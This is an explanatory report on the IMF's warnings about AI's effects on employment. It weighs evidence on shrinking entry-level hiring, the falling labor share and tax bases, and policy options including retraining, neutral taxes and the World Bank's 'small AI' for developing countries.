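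The note also gives a more hopeful picture of job growth. Between 2021 and 2024, professional occupations increased their share of job postings the most, above all in health care, but also in engineering, legal services and data analysis. The share fell for freight handlers and drivers, and also for software developers, even though little of their work is routine. Online postings underrepresent low-paid work, so they may miss some of the growth in restaurant jobs. Demand for nurses also comes largely from an aging population, not from AI. These professional jobs pay better than café work, but a displaced office clerk could start in a café within a week, while becoming a nurse would take years of training.

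## What happens to first jobs

In Bangkok, Georgieva said the people to worry about first are those just entering the labor market. If AI does the routine tasks that teach beginners an occupation, they lose both the job and the training they need to move up, whereas an office clerk who ends up working in a café has at least had the office job. Fore reported that Georgieva doubted any young person would want "to be a barista in a coffee shop as their professional future".

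This will happen only if AI can do beginners' work, firms respond by hiring fewer beginners instead of giving them harder work, and beginners have no other good way to learn.

### Why a firm might stop training juniors

A firm pays to train its junior staff, but a rival can then hire them. This gives the firm a reason to stop hiring juniors, even though it will eventually run short of experienced staff.

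Suppose an accounting firm pays a trainee $50,000 a year for two years. Her simple work is worth $40,000 a year to the firm, so training her costs $20,000. Once trained, she brings in $90,000 a year and earns $80,000, so the firm recovers the $20,000 if she stays two more years.

If AI can do the simple work for $5,000 a year, the trainee's work is worth no more than that, because the firm could use the software instead. Training her now costs $90,000, and she would have to stay for nine years afterwards for the firm to recover it. A rival that trains nobody can offer her $85,000 and still make $5,000 a year from her work. If every firm decides not to train people for this reason, the profession runs short of experienced accountants, even though each firm made a sensible choice.

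Trainees could preserve the arrangement by working for less. But in this example they would have to accept $15,000 a year to keep the firm's costs unchanged, and few people could live on that.

AI could also help juniors take on harder work sooner. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) point out in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* that, in experiments, AI consistently raises the productivity of less experienced workers most. In their model, AI reduces demand for juniors by taking over simple tasks and letting each junior do more of the remaining ones, but increases it if juniors become good enough to do some of the seniors' work. In job postings at firms that had adopted AI, they found that tasks AI can do had become less common in junior jobs, but they saw little sign of senior tasks moving to juniors.

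### Young workers in American payroll records

Much of the debate about first jobs concerns *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The study tracks full-time workers at a fixed set of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could do. Ranking occupations by the Felten, Raj and Seamans index, on which the IMF bases its scores, gives similar results.

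Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The researchers calculate that this left employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the rest. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Total employment in the age group fell by only 2%, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

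Young people who already had jobs in exposed occupations became less likely to leave them. The gap came from hiring, which fits the decline in job postings that the IMF found. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Some users hand over a whole task, while others work through it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. There was no such pattern in occupations where users tend to work with the model. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because it isn't obvious why high interest rates, for example, would affect the first group of occupations more.

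AI may hurt beginners but not their older colleagues because, the researchers suggest, beginners rely mostly on what courses and textbooks teach, which AI can reproduce, while experienced workers know much that nobody has written down. The evidence for this is thin. Young workers' employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation.

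The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger than the average employer. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, and changes in how the government weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The gap looks real in white-collar industries, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole country.

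Government payroll data point in the same direction. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses records that link workers to their employers to compare industries within each state. Tucker found that in the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

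Exposure shows where AI could replace beginners, but a more direct test is whether firms that use AI hire fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the online résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of the firms had, but they accounted for about 16% of employment.

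Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at non-adopters, as it had since 2015. The researchers also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that affects a whole company, such as a bad year for sales, and again found a relative decline of about 9%. Slower hiring explained most of the decline. Juniors at adopters left less often, and slightly more of them were promoted.

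The main evidence on the other side is a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so rigid labor laws wouldn't have hidden an effect.

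Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't, and their data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Employment did fall among young Danes in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots were no more likely to have cut young workers than workplaces that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should be steeper at the firms using them.

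The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they define adoption differently. Most Danish employers in these occupations had taken some initiative with chatbots, whereas few American firms had advertised for someone to build AI into their operations. An accounts department may keep the same number of trainees if it only gives its accountants a chatbot, but fewer if it redesigns its work around AI. The Danish records end in 2024, but that can't fully explain the difference, since American adopters had already reduced junior employment by the middle of that year.

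The American decline came surprisingly early, when ChatGPT could do little of a junior's job without help. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest firms stopped filling positions they expected AI to take over soon. If so, firms that had not yet adopted AI may have done the same, and a comparison like the Danish one would not show it. Hiring could also recover if those firms expected too much of AI. That seemed more likely in 2023 than it does now, when AI can complete tasks that take a person a day.

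Humlum and Vestergaard's study also offers some encouragement for beginners. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often office work or IT support, where formal qualifications matter less. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. AI may have given them expertise that would otherwise have taken longer to acquire. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change occupation. These workers had also already found a first job.

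### Explanations other than AI

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms had hired heavily after the pandemic, more graduates were competing for office work, and many juniors were working from home. Any of these could have reduced hiring of young people in occupations whose work AI can do.

The table shows how the gap in the ADP records changes after adjusting for some of these differences between occupations. It compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018.

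| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much high rates hurt office work. Using a different test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms adopting AI didn't respond differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Tucker finds a larger possible role for interest rates, which may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025 but don't seem to explain why hiring dropped so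 quickly. The gap in the ADP records has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Overhiring in 2021 and 2022 is most plausible at technology companies, but the ADP results hardly change when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. Exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic. Young workers' relative employment in them rose to about 13 points above its level in 2018 and 2019, then fell by about 30. The fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but relative employment fell another 17 points. Hosseini and Lichtinger can rule out corrections that affected all the juniors in an industry or all the staff of a firm. They can't rule out as firmly that the firms that later adopted AI had hired too many juniors in particular, although junior employment at those firms showed no unusual trend in the two years before adoption.

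A surplus of graduates, or a decline in what they learned during the pandemic, is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Adjusting for education halves the gap in the table. In a second sample of firms, with records going back only to 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. If AI is best at what people learn in college, it should do the most damage in occupations full of graduates, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate AI's effect from that of education.

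A surplus of graduates shouldn't directly reduce demand for young people without degrees, so their employment is a useful check on that explanation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* shows a similar gap between exposed and less exposed jobs in occupations with few graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), updated with figures for 2026, compares occupations by how much their exposure has risen as AI improved. In the quarter of occupations with the largest rise, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% from early 2023 to early 2026, and the number of those without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15%. Graduates who can't find professional work may be taking clerical jobs from people without degrees, but a surplus of graduates alone doesn't explain why the losses are largest in the occupations where exposure has risen most.

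The Economist describes research by Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, who found that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling before ChatGPT, and that they fell as sharply for senior workers as for juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge differences before ChatGPT in their own data, which is one reason they call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger's evidence is stronger here because firms that adopted AI and those that didn't had followed similar trends for years beforehand.

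The Google economists' finding about senior postings is consistent with the payroll data. If firms stop recruiting at every level, most senior workers keep their jobs, but people leaving college struggle to find one. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. The employment rate of Americans aged 18 to 24 fell by more than 2 percentage points from April 2023 to December 2025, with no comparable fall among older workers, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*.

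The St. Louis Fed economists behind those figures attributed about a third of the rise in youth unemployment to growing demand for AI skills. This means employers expect more of beginners, whereas Georgieva's explanation is that software has taken over beginners' tasks. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weakness. It adds that hiring is low across the economy and that only about one in ten young graduates works in technology.

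However, low hiring can't easily explain the whole pattern. It should hurt exposed occupations more if they hire more people straight from college, as many do. But the ADP records show a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations hire beginners in more similar ways.

Remote work remains the least settled explanation. Higher Ed Dive reports New York Fed research which found that, in jobs that people can do remotely, unemployment rose by one percentage point among young workers and fell slightly among older ones. The researchers studied a large company that was willing to train inexperienced people when they sat near their colleagues, but avoided hiring them when distance made teaching harder. In the ADP records, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only slightly. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles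 and job postings, found that remote work explains much more. If they are right, young people are losing their training much as Georgieva fears, but mainly because of remote work rather than AI.

### Out of work or in worse jobs

Young people who can't get an office job may keep looking, wait, or take whatever work is available. The unemployment rate counts only those who keep looking.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026, which may have been the first when AI was used widely enough at work to affect a whole graduating class. They used the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Because unemployment is always high just after graduation, they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with those of the previous four summers. Unemployment among these graduates didn't jump in 2026, and it didn't rise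 significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

This is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment but weaker evidence against a slow decline that began in 2023, since the earlier summers would already include part of that decline. A graduate who works in a café also counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can't be used to tell whether the outcome Georgieva described is happening.

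The American job mix has been stable too. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, and the Brookings Institution found no widespread disruption in how workers were distributed across occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reported that the mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that this had begun before AI came into wide use. One faint exception was that the youngest graduates' occupations had become a little more different from those of graduates aged 25 to 34.

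National employment should look stable even if the ADP figures are right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the age group would have about 12% more jobs, but the whole sample only about 1% more. The Yale analysis can therefore rule out a general upheaval, but it is too coarse to settle what has happened to first jobs.

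Data on underemployment are more relevant to Georgieva's coffee shop example. The share of recent American graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over the past three years, but the Economic Policy Institute notes that it is still lower than in 2017. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* also finds no sign of young graduates moving to occupations outside their field. Her example of the barista is therefore a warning about what could happen to graduates in general, rather than a description of their situation now.

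In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored each college major by how exposed to AI its recent graduates' usual occupations were. They found that for new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. The fall in earnings qualifies the ADP finding that pay has barely changed, because pay within an exposed occupation can hold steady while people who expected to enter it earn less somewhere else.

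These studies count jobs, hires and pay, which can support the first half of Georgieva's argument, but none of them measures what young people have failed to learn. The loss of training would show up years later, in a shortage of experienced workers or in the careers of people who started late.

### Tharman and Banga on first jobs

Georgieva's fellow panelists disagreed about how far this has gone. Tharman said there was already less demand at "the first rung in employment". In Singapore, 74.4% of university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4% a year earlier. That is a large drop for one year, but the figures don't show how much of it AI caused.

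He also worried about graduates who wait a year and then compete with the next class. Suppose 1,000 people graduate every year and employers offer 950 suitable jobs. Fifty miss out in the first year. The next year 1,050 people compete for 950 jobs and 100 miss out. By the fifth year 250 are without a suitable job, even though hiring fell only once. In practice many would settle for other work, but they would lose the training. Tharman said they also lose "trust in the future".

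His claims about the United States went further. According to Vesti.bg (2026), he said demand for graduates there had fallen for the first time in a century and their pay advantage had shrunk considerably. The job market for young graduates has weakened. University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree* (2026) uses New York Fed data to show that their unemployment rate has been higher than that of all workers since 2022, a reversal of the usual pattern. But the Economic Policy Institute finds that employment has grown in the occupations young graduates typically enter, which is hard to reconcile with a general fall in demand for them.

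The claim about pay also seems too strong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Chandar on slower growth in graduates' pay advantage over recent decades, rather than a large fall. A sizable part of the slowdown reflects lower average skills among graduates, so it doesn't reliably measure demand for them. As for "a century", economists have to infer demand for graduates from their pay and numbers, and unemployment figures since 2022 can't establish a historic break.

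Banga was more skeptical, saying that job losses from AI were possible but not yet proven, according to ThaiPublica's *Small AI” เปิดโอกาสประเทศกำลังพัฒนา* (2026). If he meant that no one has proven AI is the cause, the strongest American studies don't contradict him, since the researchers who reported the 19% figure say their own results don't prove it either. But young people can suffer even if entry-level jobs don't disappear. The evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners in exposed occupations is much stronger than the evidence about why.

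Banga was speaking about emerging markets, and he expects most of the disruption to happen in advanced economies. The IMF's research on job postings supports him so far, although researchers at his own institution found a steep fall in listings for the most replaceable office jobs in South Asia. He is also concerned about the roughly 1.2 billion people in developing countries who will reach working age over the next 15 years, most of whom would not have started out in an accounting firm even without AI.

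Much of the disagreement is therefore about which countries are in question and how much proof is needed. Tharman wanted governments to act before falling demand in rich economies becomes a crisis. The effects of lost training could take a long time to prove, because a firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 may not run short of experienced staff until the 2030s.

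## What governments are urged to do

In Bangkok, Georgieva urged governments to adopt measures that included lifelong learning, Vesti.bg reported. Lifelong learning and most of the other measures cost money, so they depend on whether governments can still raise enough revenue if less of a country's income goes to workers.

### How AI could shrink the tax base

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, such as machines, software and companies. AI can lower it directly. Suppose an insurance company stops paying its clerks $1 million a year and buys software for $400,000 instead. The insurer's owners keep the $600,000 it saves, at least until competitors force it to cut its prices. The software company receives the other $400,000 but pays only part of it to its own staff.

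Whether this happens across a whole economy depends on how readily firms replace workers with capital, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and owners $40, and the price of capital then halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as much capital per worker at half the price, so the labor share stays at 60%. *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) explains that economists long thought the economy worked roughly this way. If the elasticity is 1.5, firms use about 2.8 times as much capital per worker. They then pay owners about $57 for every $60 in wages, and the labor share falls to about 51%. AI agents could raise the elasticity, because a firm can replace a clerk with an agent more easily than with office equipment.

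Governments often tax capital less than labor, as TechSpot noted in its report on a 2024 IMF paper about AI and public finances. If a government taxes labor income at 30% and capital income at 15%, a fall in the labor share from 60% to 55% would reduce its revenue from 24% to 23.25% of total income, assuming total income stays the same.

| Revenue, as a share of national income | Labor share of 60% | Labor share of 55% |
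|---|---|---|
| From labor, taxed at 30% | 18% | 16.5% |
| From capital, taxed at 15% | 6% | 6.75% |
| Total | 24% | 23.25% |

National income would have to be about 3.2% higher (24 ÷ 23.25) to raise the same sum. With the extra half point of growth a year that Georgieva hopes for, that would take between six and seven years.

But teachers' pay and pensions tend to rise with national income, so most governments need the same share of that income each year. In that case, growth can't close the gap. The government in the example would have to raise its tax on capital to about 16.7% or its tax on labor to about 31.4%. Both increases look small, though the higher labor tax would make it even more attractive to replace workers.

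### Whether the labor share is already falling

The labor share in the United States fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *'I don't think there's a floor'*. Output grew by 1.7% while hours worked rose by 0.3%, and pay was flat or slightly lower after inflation.

AI's role is harder to establish. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the fall in the labor share largely predate the AI boom. Research by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, quoted in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026), supports him. It found that in 2022 the US labor share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

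Other economists give AI a larger role in the decline. S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor since the pandemic, because companies are investing so much in data centers and the returns go largely to shareholders. AI could well have sped up a decline that had already begun, probably mainly by raising profits, since the job losses are still too small to matter much.

The labor share was falling before AI agents existed, so Haver Analytics seems wrong to call its decline the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting them. The decline also doesn't have to continue. In the 1990s a handful of technology companies took the first gains, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco sees no guarantee that this will happen again, and thinks the labor share could fall below 50%.

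### Taxes that neither favor nor impede automation

In her October article, Georgieva advised governments to avoid taxes that excessively favor or impede automation. Suppose a company can pay an employee $50,000 or spend $52,000 on software to do the same work. The employee is cheaper, but a $5,000 payroll tax would make the software cheaper, so the tax would eliminate a job without making the economy more efficient. A heavy import duty on software could have the opposite effect, leaving people to do work that software does better.

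The IMF (2024) warned that some corporate tax incentives encourage companies to replace workers, while corporate taxes in many developing countries discourage automation and may stop those countries from catching up. "Neutral" taxes would therefore mean smaller tax breaks for automation in some countries and larger ones in others.

The IMF advised governments against taxing AI investment and suggested higher taxes on corporate profits, interest, dividends and capital gains, according to the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*. Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that people would ultimately bear the burden of an AI tax. They would rather tax rents, meaning profits beyond what investors needed to make a project worthwhile. If a company would have built its software for a profit of $10 million and earns $30 million,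 a government can take part of the other $20 million without stopping the project. In practice, it is hard to tell which profits are rents and in which country the company earned them.

Brookings also opposes taxes on robots and computing power but proposes a different replacement. It argues that if taxing work becomes less viable, governments must rely more on consumption taxes. An advantage of these taxes is that they reach wealthy people when they spend, whatever the source of their money. But poorer households spend more of what they earn, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of their income unless the government gives some of it back.

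The choice also affects generations differently. In the model by Che and colleagues, the shift of income toward capital favors older households that own assets over younger ones that live on wages. Redistribution can reduce the gap but lowers efficiency, by an amount that depends on a country's budget and the age of its population. Raising payroll taxes would hit the same young workers whose first jobs are at risk.

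### Tracking employment

Georgieva's first measure for workers is to track what AI is doing to jobs. Governments already count jobs, but their surveys were not designed to show AI's effects. The monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate has a much smaller sample than the ADP payroll records, which makes it hard to compare narrow age groups by exposure to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Studies also tend to follow occupations that exist today, so they can miss work that AI creates.

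A government that linked its education records to its payroll records could see within months whether this year's graduates are finding the kind of work that last year's did. More data would still leave some arguments unsettled, such as the one about AI and interest rates.

### Education and lifelong learning

Georgieva wants schools to teach the cognitive, creative and technical skills that people need to use AI. In Madrid, she said that continuous learning and training in technology should be mandatory, Folha de Pernambuco reported.

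More education isn't enough by itself. In Thailand, which hosted the meetings, 3.9% of people aged 15 to 24 were unemployed in 2025, but the rate was 13.2% among those with postsecondary education, according to the IMF's *Graduating into Uncertainty* (2026). The pattern is common in Asia. Some of these graduates can afford to wait for a good job, while poorer young people must take what they can find. Still, a country with this problem needs more suitable jobs as well as more graduates. Thailand's investment board received applications for 48 digital projects worth $27.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly for data centers and cloud services, which employ few people once they are built.

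### What to do for those who lose

On the 16 October panel, Tiff Macklem compared AI with the opening of trade. Trade created great wealth and lifted millions of people out of poverty, but many others lost their livelihoods when manufacturers moved jobs to China and elsewhere. According to the Associated Press, he said, "You have to find a way to help the losers," or there will be a backlash.

AI's effects may be less geographically concentrated than those of trade, since every city has offices, but a town that depends on call centers could suffer much as factory towns did.

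Unemployment insurance is the most immediate help on Georgieva's list, and it matters most in a downturn. An IMF speech from May 2024, published in Eurasia Review as *Crisis Amplifier?*, cites research that found nearly 90% of automation-related job losses in the United States since the mid-1980s came in the first year of a recession. A government that waits for layoffs may therefore have very little time to improve its insurance.

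Unemployment insurance normally pays people who have lost a job, but the clearest harm from AI so far is to people who haven't yet had one. Graduates who can't find a first job have usually paid no contributions and can claim little or nothing, and neither can most informal workers in poor countries. Georgieva's list therefore has to include other help for these groups, such as training and first-job schemes.

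### Retraining and first-job schemes

The IMF recommends labor-market programs, but its *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Adjustment* calls the record of many of them "mixed" and says they may be too small for the problem. The paper gives no figures for how many participants find work.

Tharman asked governments to work with companies to secure first jobs for graduates, and to offer more internships and training inside firms. Governments could also pay part of a beginner's salary for a while. A subsidy for the accounting trainee in the earlier example would have to last until her work was worth what she cost to employ.

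Help with job hunting may only move unemployment around. If employers want 950 graduates and 1,000 apply, coaching changes who the unlucky 50 are.

### Flexible hiring rules

Georgieva also wants to preserve labor-market flexibility, so that firms can hire the people they need. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Adjustment* argues that companies create fewer jobs, or pay less, when hiring and firing are expensive. In the US labor market of roughly 160 million people, about 60 million start a job each year and about as many leave one. An economy with that much movement can shift people from shrinking to growing kinds of work without large layoffs.

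The IMF prefers to protect workers rather than particular jobs. It considers furlough schemes, which pay firms to keep idle staff, useful in a recession because the work will come back. But if AI has permanently taken over the work, the same scheme only delays the search for another job.

That argument holds only if there is other work to move to. The American labor market is among the most flexible in the world, yet beginners are struggling there. The German results of Jaumotte and colleagues, in which employment fell where unions were weak, don't suggest that less protection would help either. The IMF concedes part of this in its notes on measuring countries' readiness for AI, where it acknowledges that collective bargaining can encourage firms to retrain their existing staff.

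### Why low exposure doesn't protect poorer countries

In a passage quoted in infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024), the IMF said that low exposure to AI spares poor countries some disruption at first, but that many lack the infrastructure and skilled workers to benefit from it. The IMF warned that this could widen the gap between nations. Tharman called this a "new divergence" on the Bangkok panel, according to The Business Times.

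The IMF and the World Bank differ on how large the missed gains are. In Singapore, about 40% of jobs are highly complementary to AI, compared with 3% in Laos, according to Hennig and Khan in the IMF article *How artificial intelligence will affect Asia's economies*. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is much more hopeful. It estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in rich ones, and that only 4.5% of jobs in developing economies are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. The World Bank's average includes middle-income countries that are far better off than Laos, and the two institutions score jobs differently.

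Developing economies do not yet use AI as widely as they could. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, value the time that AI already saves at about $2.7 trillion, but find that in developing economies its use has hardly spread beyond a small group of professionals. Not having English as an official language is a measurable obstacle to its use. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, and 2.2 billion people are still offline.

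### Closing the road out of farming

The more serious danger is to jobs that don't exist yet. Countries have usually grown richer as people left farms for factories and offices. Suppose a farm worker produces $2,000 worth of goods a year and a call center worker produces $6,000. If 100 people make the move, annual output rises by $400,000, even if neither farms nor call centers become more productive. If software answers the calls instead, those 100 people stay on the farm. The country misses out on that growth, but nobody has lost a job and the loss doesn't appear in any exposure figure.

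In its October outlook for Asia, the IMF said low exposure to AI may help India and its neighbors at first but could become a structural problem if AI makes it harder to move into manufacturing and services, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. This is still mostly a worry about the future, but the fall in South Asian call center and software job listings is an early reason to take it seriously.

The 1.2 billion young people whom Banga is concerned about amount to 80 million a year. Current projections put the number of new jobs at only 400 to 600 million, according to GovInsider's *Job creation should be a priority for all, says World Bank* (2026). This implies a gap of 600 to 800 million jobs. The true gap is probably smaller, since some young people will study longer or stay at home, but it is still very large. The IMF estimates that developing Asia alone will need 150 million new jobs within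 ten years, according to Bangkokbiznews' *IMF ชี้ AI ทำให้ความต้องการจ้างงานลด 10%* (2026).

### The AI Preparedness Index

To judge how ready a country is to adopt AI, the IMF scores it from 0 to 1 in its AI Preparedness Index. The index covers 174 economies and has four parts, which the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* sets out:

- digital infrastructure, such as internet access and its cost, secure servers and online public services
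- human capital and labor market policies, including schooling, digital skills, retraining and social protection
- innovation and economic integration, including research spending, credit and trade barriers
- regulation and ethics, meaning how well laws adapt to digital business and how effective the government is

The IMF treats the first two as foundations and the others as a second stage. It puts every indicator on the same scale with a simple formula:

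Score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If internet use ranges from 10 to 100 people per 100 across countries, a country where 55 people per 100 are online scores (55 − 10) ÷ 90, or 0.5. The IMF averages the indicators within each of the four parts, then averages the parts. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.63, India 0.49 and Bangladesh 0.38, according to NDTV.

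Georgieva wrote that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries. The gap is real, but the "three times" figure depends partly on the formula, which gives the worst country in the sample a zero even if it has some infrastructure. With the range above, a country where 90 in 100 people are online scores 0.89 and one where 30 are online scores 0.22, so three times the share of people online produces four times the score.

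The index has other limits. It covers 2023, and several indicators rest on people's impressions, so the IMF advises against using it to rank countries. NDTV has done so anyway, as has Georgieva, who named Singapore as the leader. The index includes fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the mail but has no indicator for electricity, so a country could raise its score considerably and still lack the power to keep a computer running. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable power and more than two thirds have no dependable internet, according to the World Bank.

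Rwanda is one of the poorest countries in the world, but the World Bank notes that it scores higher than its income would suggest. It has privacy laws in line with international standards and an office for responsible AI.

### Banga's case for Small AI

Banga proposes avoiding the most expensive requirements by using "small AI". It can work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones where power and internet access are limited, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Banga said the name came out of a meeting of the Bank's jobs council, ThaiPublica reported.

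He connects it to five sectors that he expects to create jobs: infrastructure, small-scale farming, primary health care, tourism, and manufacturing that processes a country's own minerals. Bangkokbiznews' *World bank-IMF ชู 'จ้างงาน' วาระโลก* (2026) describes his example of a clinic in Indonesia, where a nurse who doesn't recognize a patient's rash photographs it and sends the picture to a doctor who covers 20 clinics. In India, a platform connects farmers and cooperatives to better seed, fertilizer, insurance, credit and selling prices.

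The clinic example shows how AI could create work instead of replacing it. A country may not have 20 doctors to staff 20 clinics. If one doctor served them all over a good connection, each clinic could open with a nurse and a technician, creating 40 jobs that the shortage of doctors would otherwise have prevented. The farming example is weaker on this point, because a farmer who gets a better price may spend more in the village but already had work.

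There are still few measured results. The World Bank reports that simple AI tutors have helped students make gains comparable to an extra year of schooling, and that handheld devices can screen for tuberculosis without a constant broadband connection. These results are worthwhile, but they concern learning and health, not employment. The Bank says that many pilots are under way and that it is harder to know which ones work.

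Scale is also a problem. If Asian governments opened 100,000 new clinics with two staff each, they would create 200,000 jobs, but developing Asia needs about 15 million a year. Banga stresses that private companies provide most jobs everywhere. Small AI could still create more jobs than the clinics would if it makes farms and small firms productive enough to hire, but nobody has yet shown that it does this on anything near the scale needed.

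### Objections to the advice

Much of Georgieva's list would suit almost any change in technology. Governments heard the same advice about lifelong learning and flexible labor markets long before ChatGPT, and the list includes no tax rates or budgets. The IMF responds that the advice should differ with a country's readiness. Well-prepared economies should concentrate on research, finance for new firms and rules that allow wide use of AI, while poorer ones should start with affordable power, digital networks and education. That is more specific, but it leaves open how a poor country should choose between spending on power and spending on schools.

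A deeper problem with retraining is that nobody knows what to train people for. Prompt engineering, for example, could lose its value before students finish a course in it. The IMF admits that future jobs are unknown and that governments often lack the information to pick winners. It suggests keeping programs open to everyone and preserving employers' incentives to train, and it hopes AI will make personalized teaching cheaper. When a firm trains its own workers, at least one employer wants the skill. But AI may make firms less willing to pay for this training, as the accounting example showed.

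Debt is the hardest constraint, and Georgieva acknowledged that "with debt already high, policymakers will need to make hard choices". In its October outlook, the IMF warned that public debt and borrowing needs are high across much of Asia and that a sudden rise in interest rates could strain budgets further, according to Mint's *Asia's uneven economic resilience faces stress tests, IMF says* (2026). Attracting private money to African infrastructure doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because Georgieva recommends using subsidies and guarantees to bring it in, and governments have to pay when guarantees are called. The IMF offers advice, training and, when necessary, financial support. Its loans can help a country through a bad year, but the country has to repay them from a tax base that AI may be eroding.
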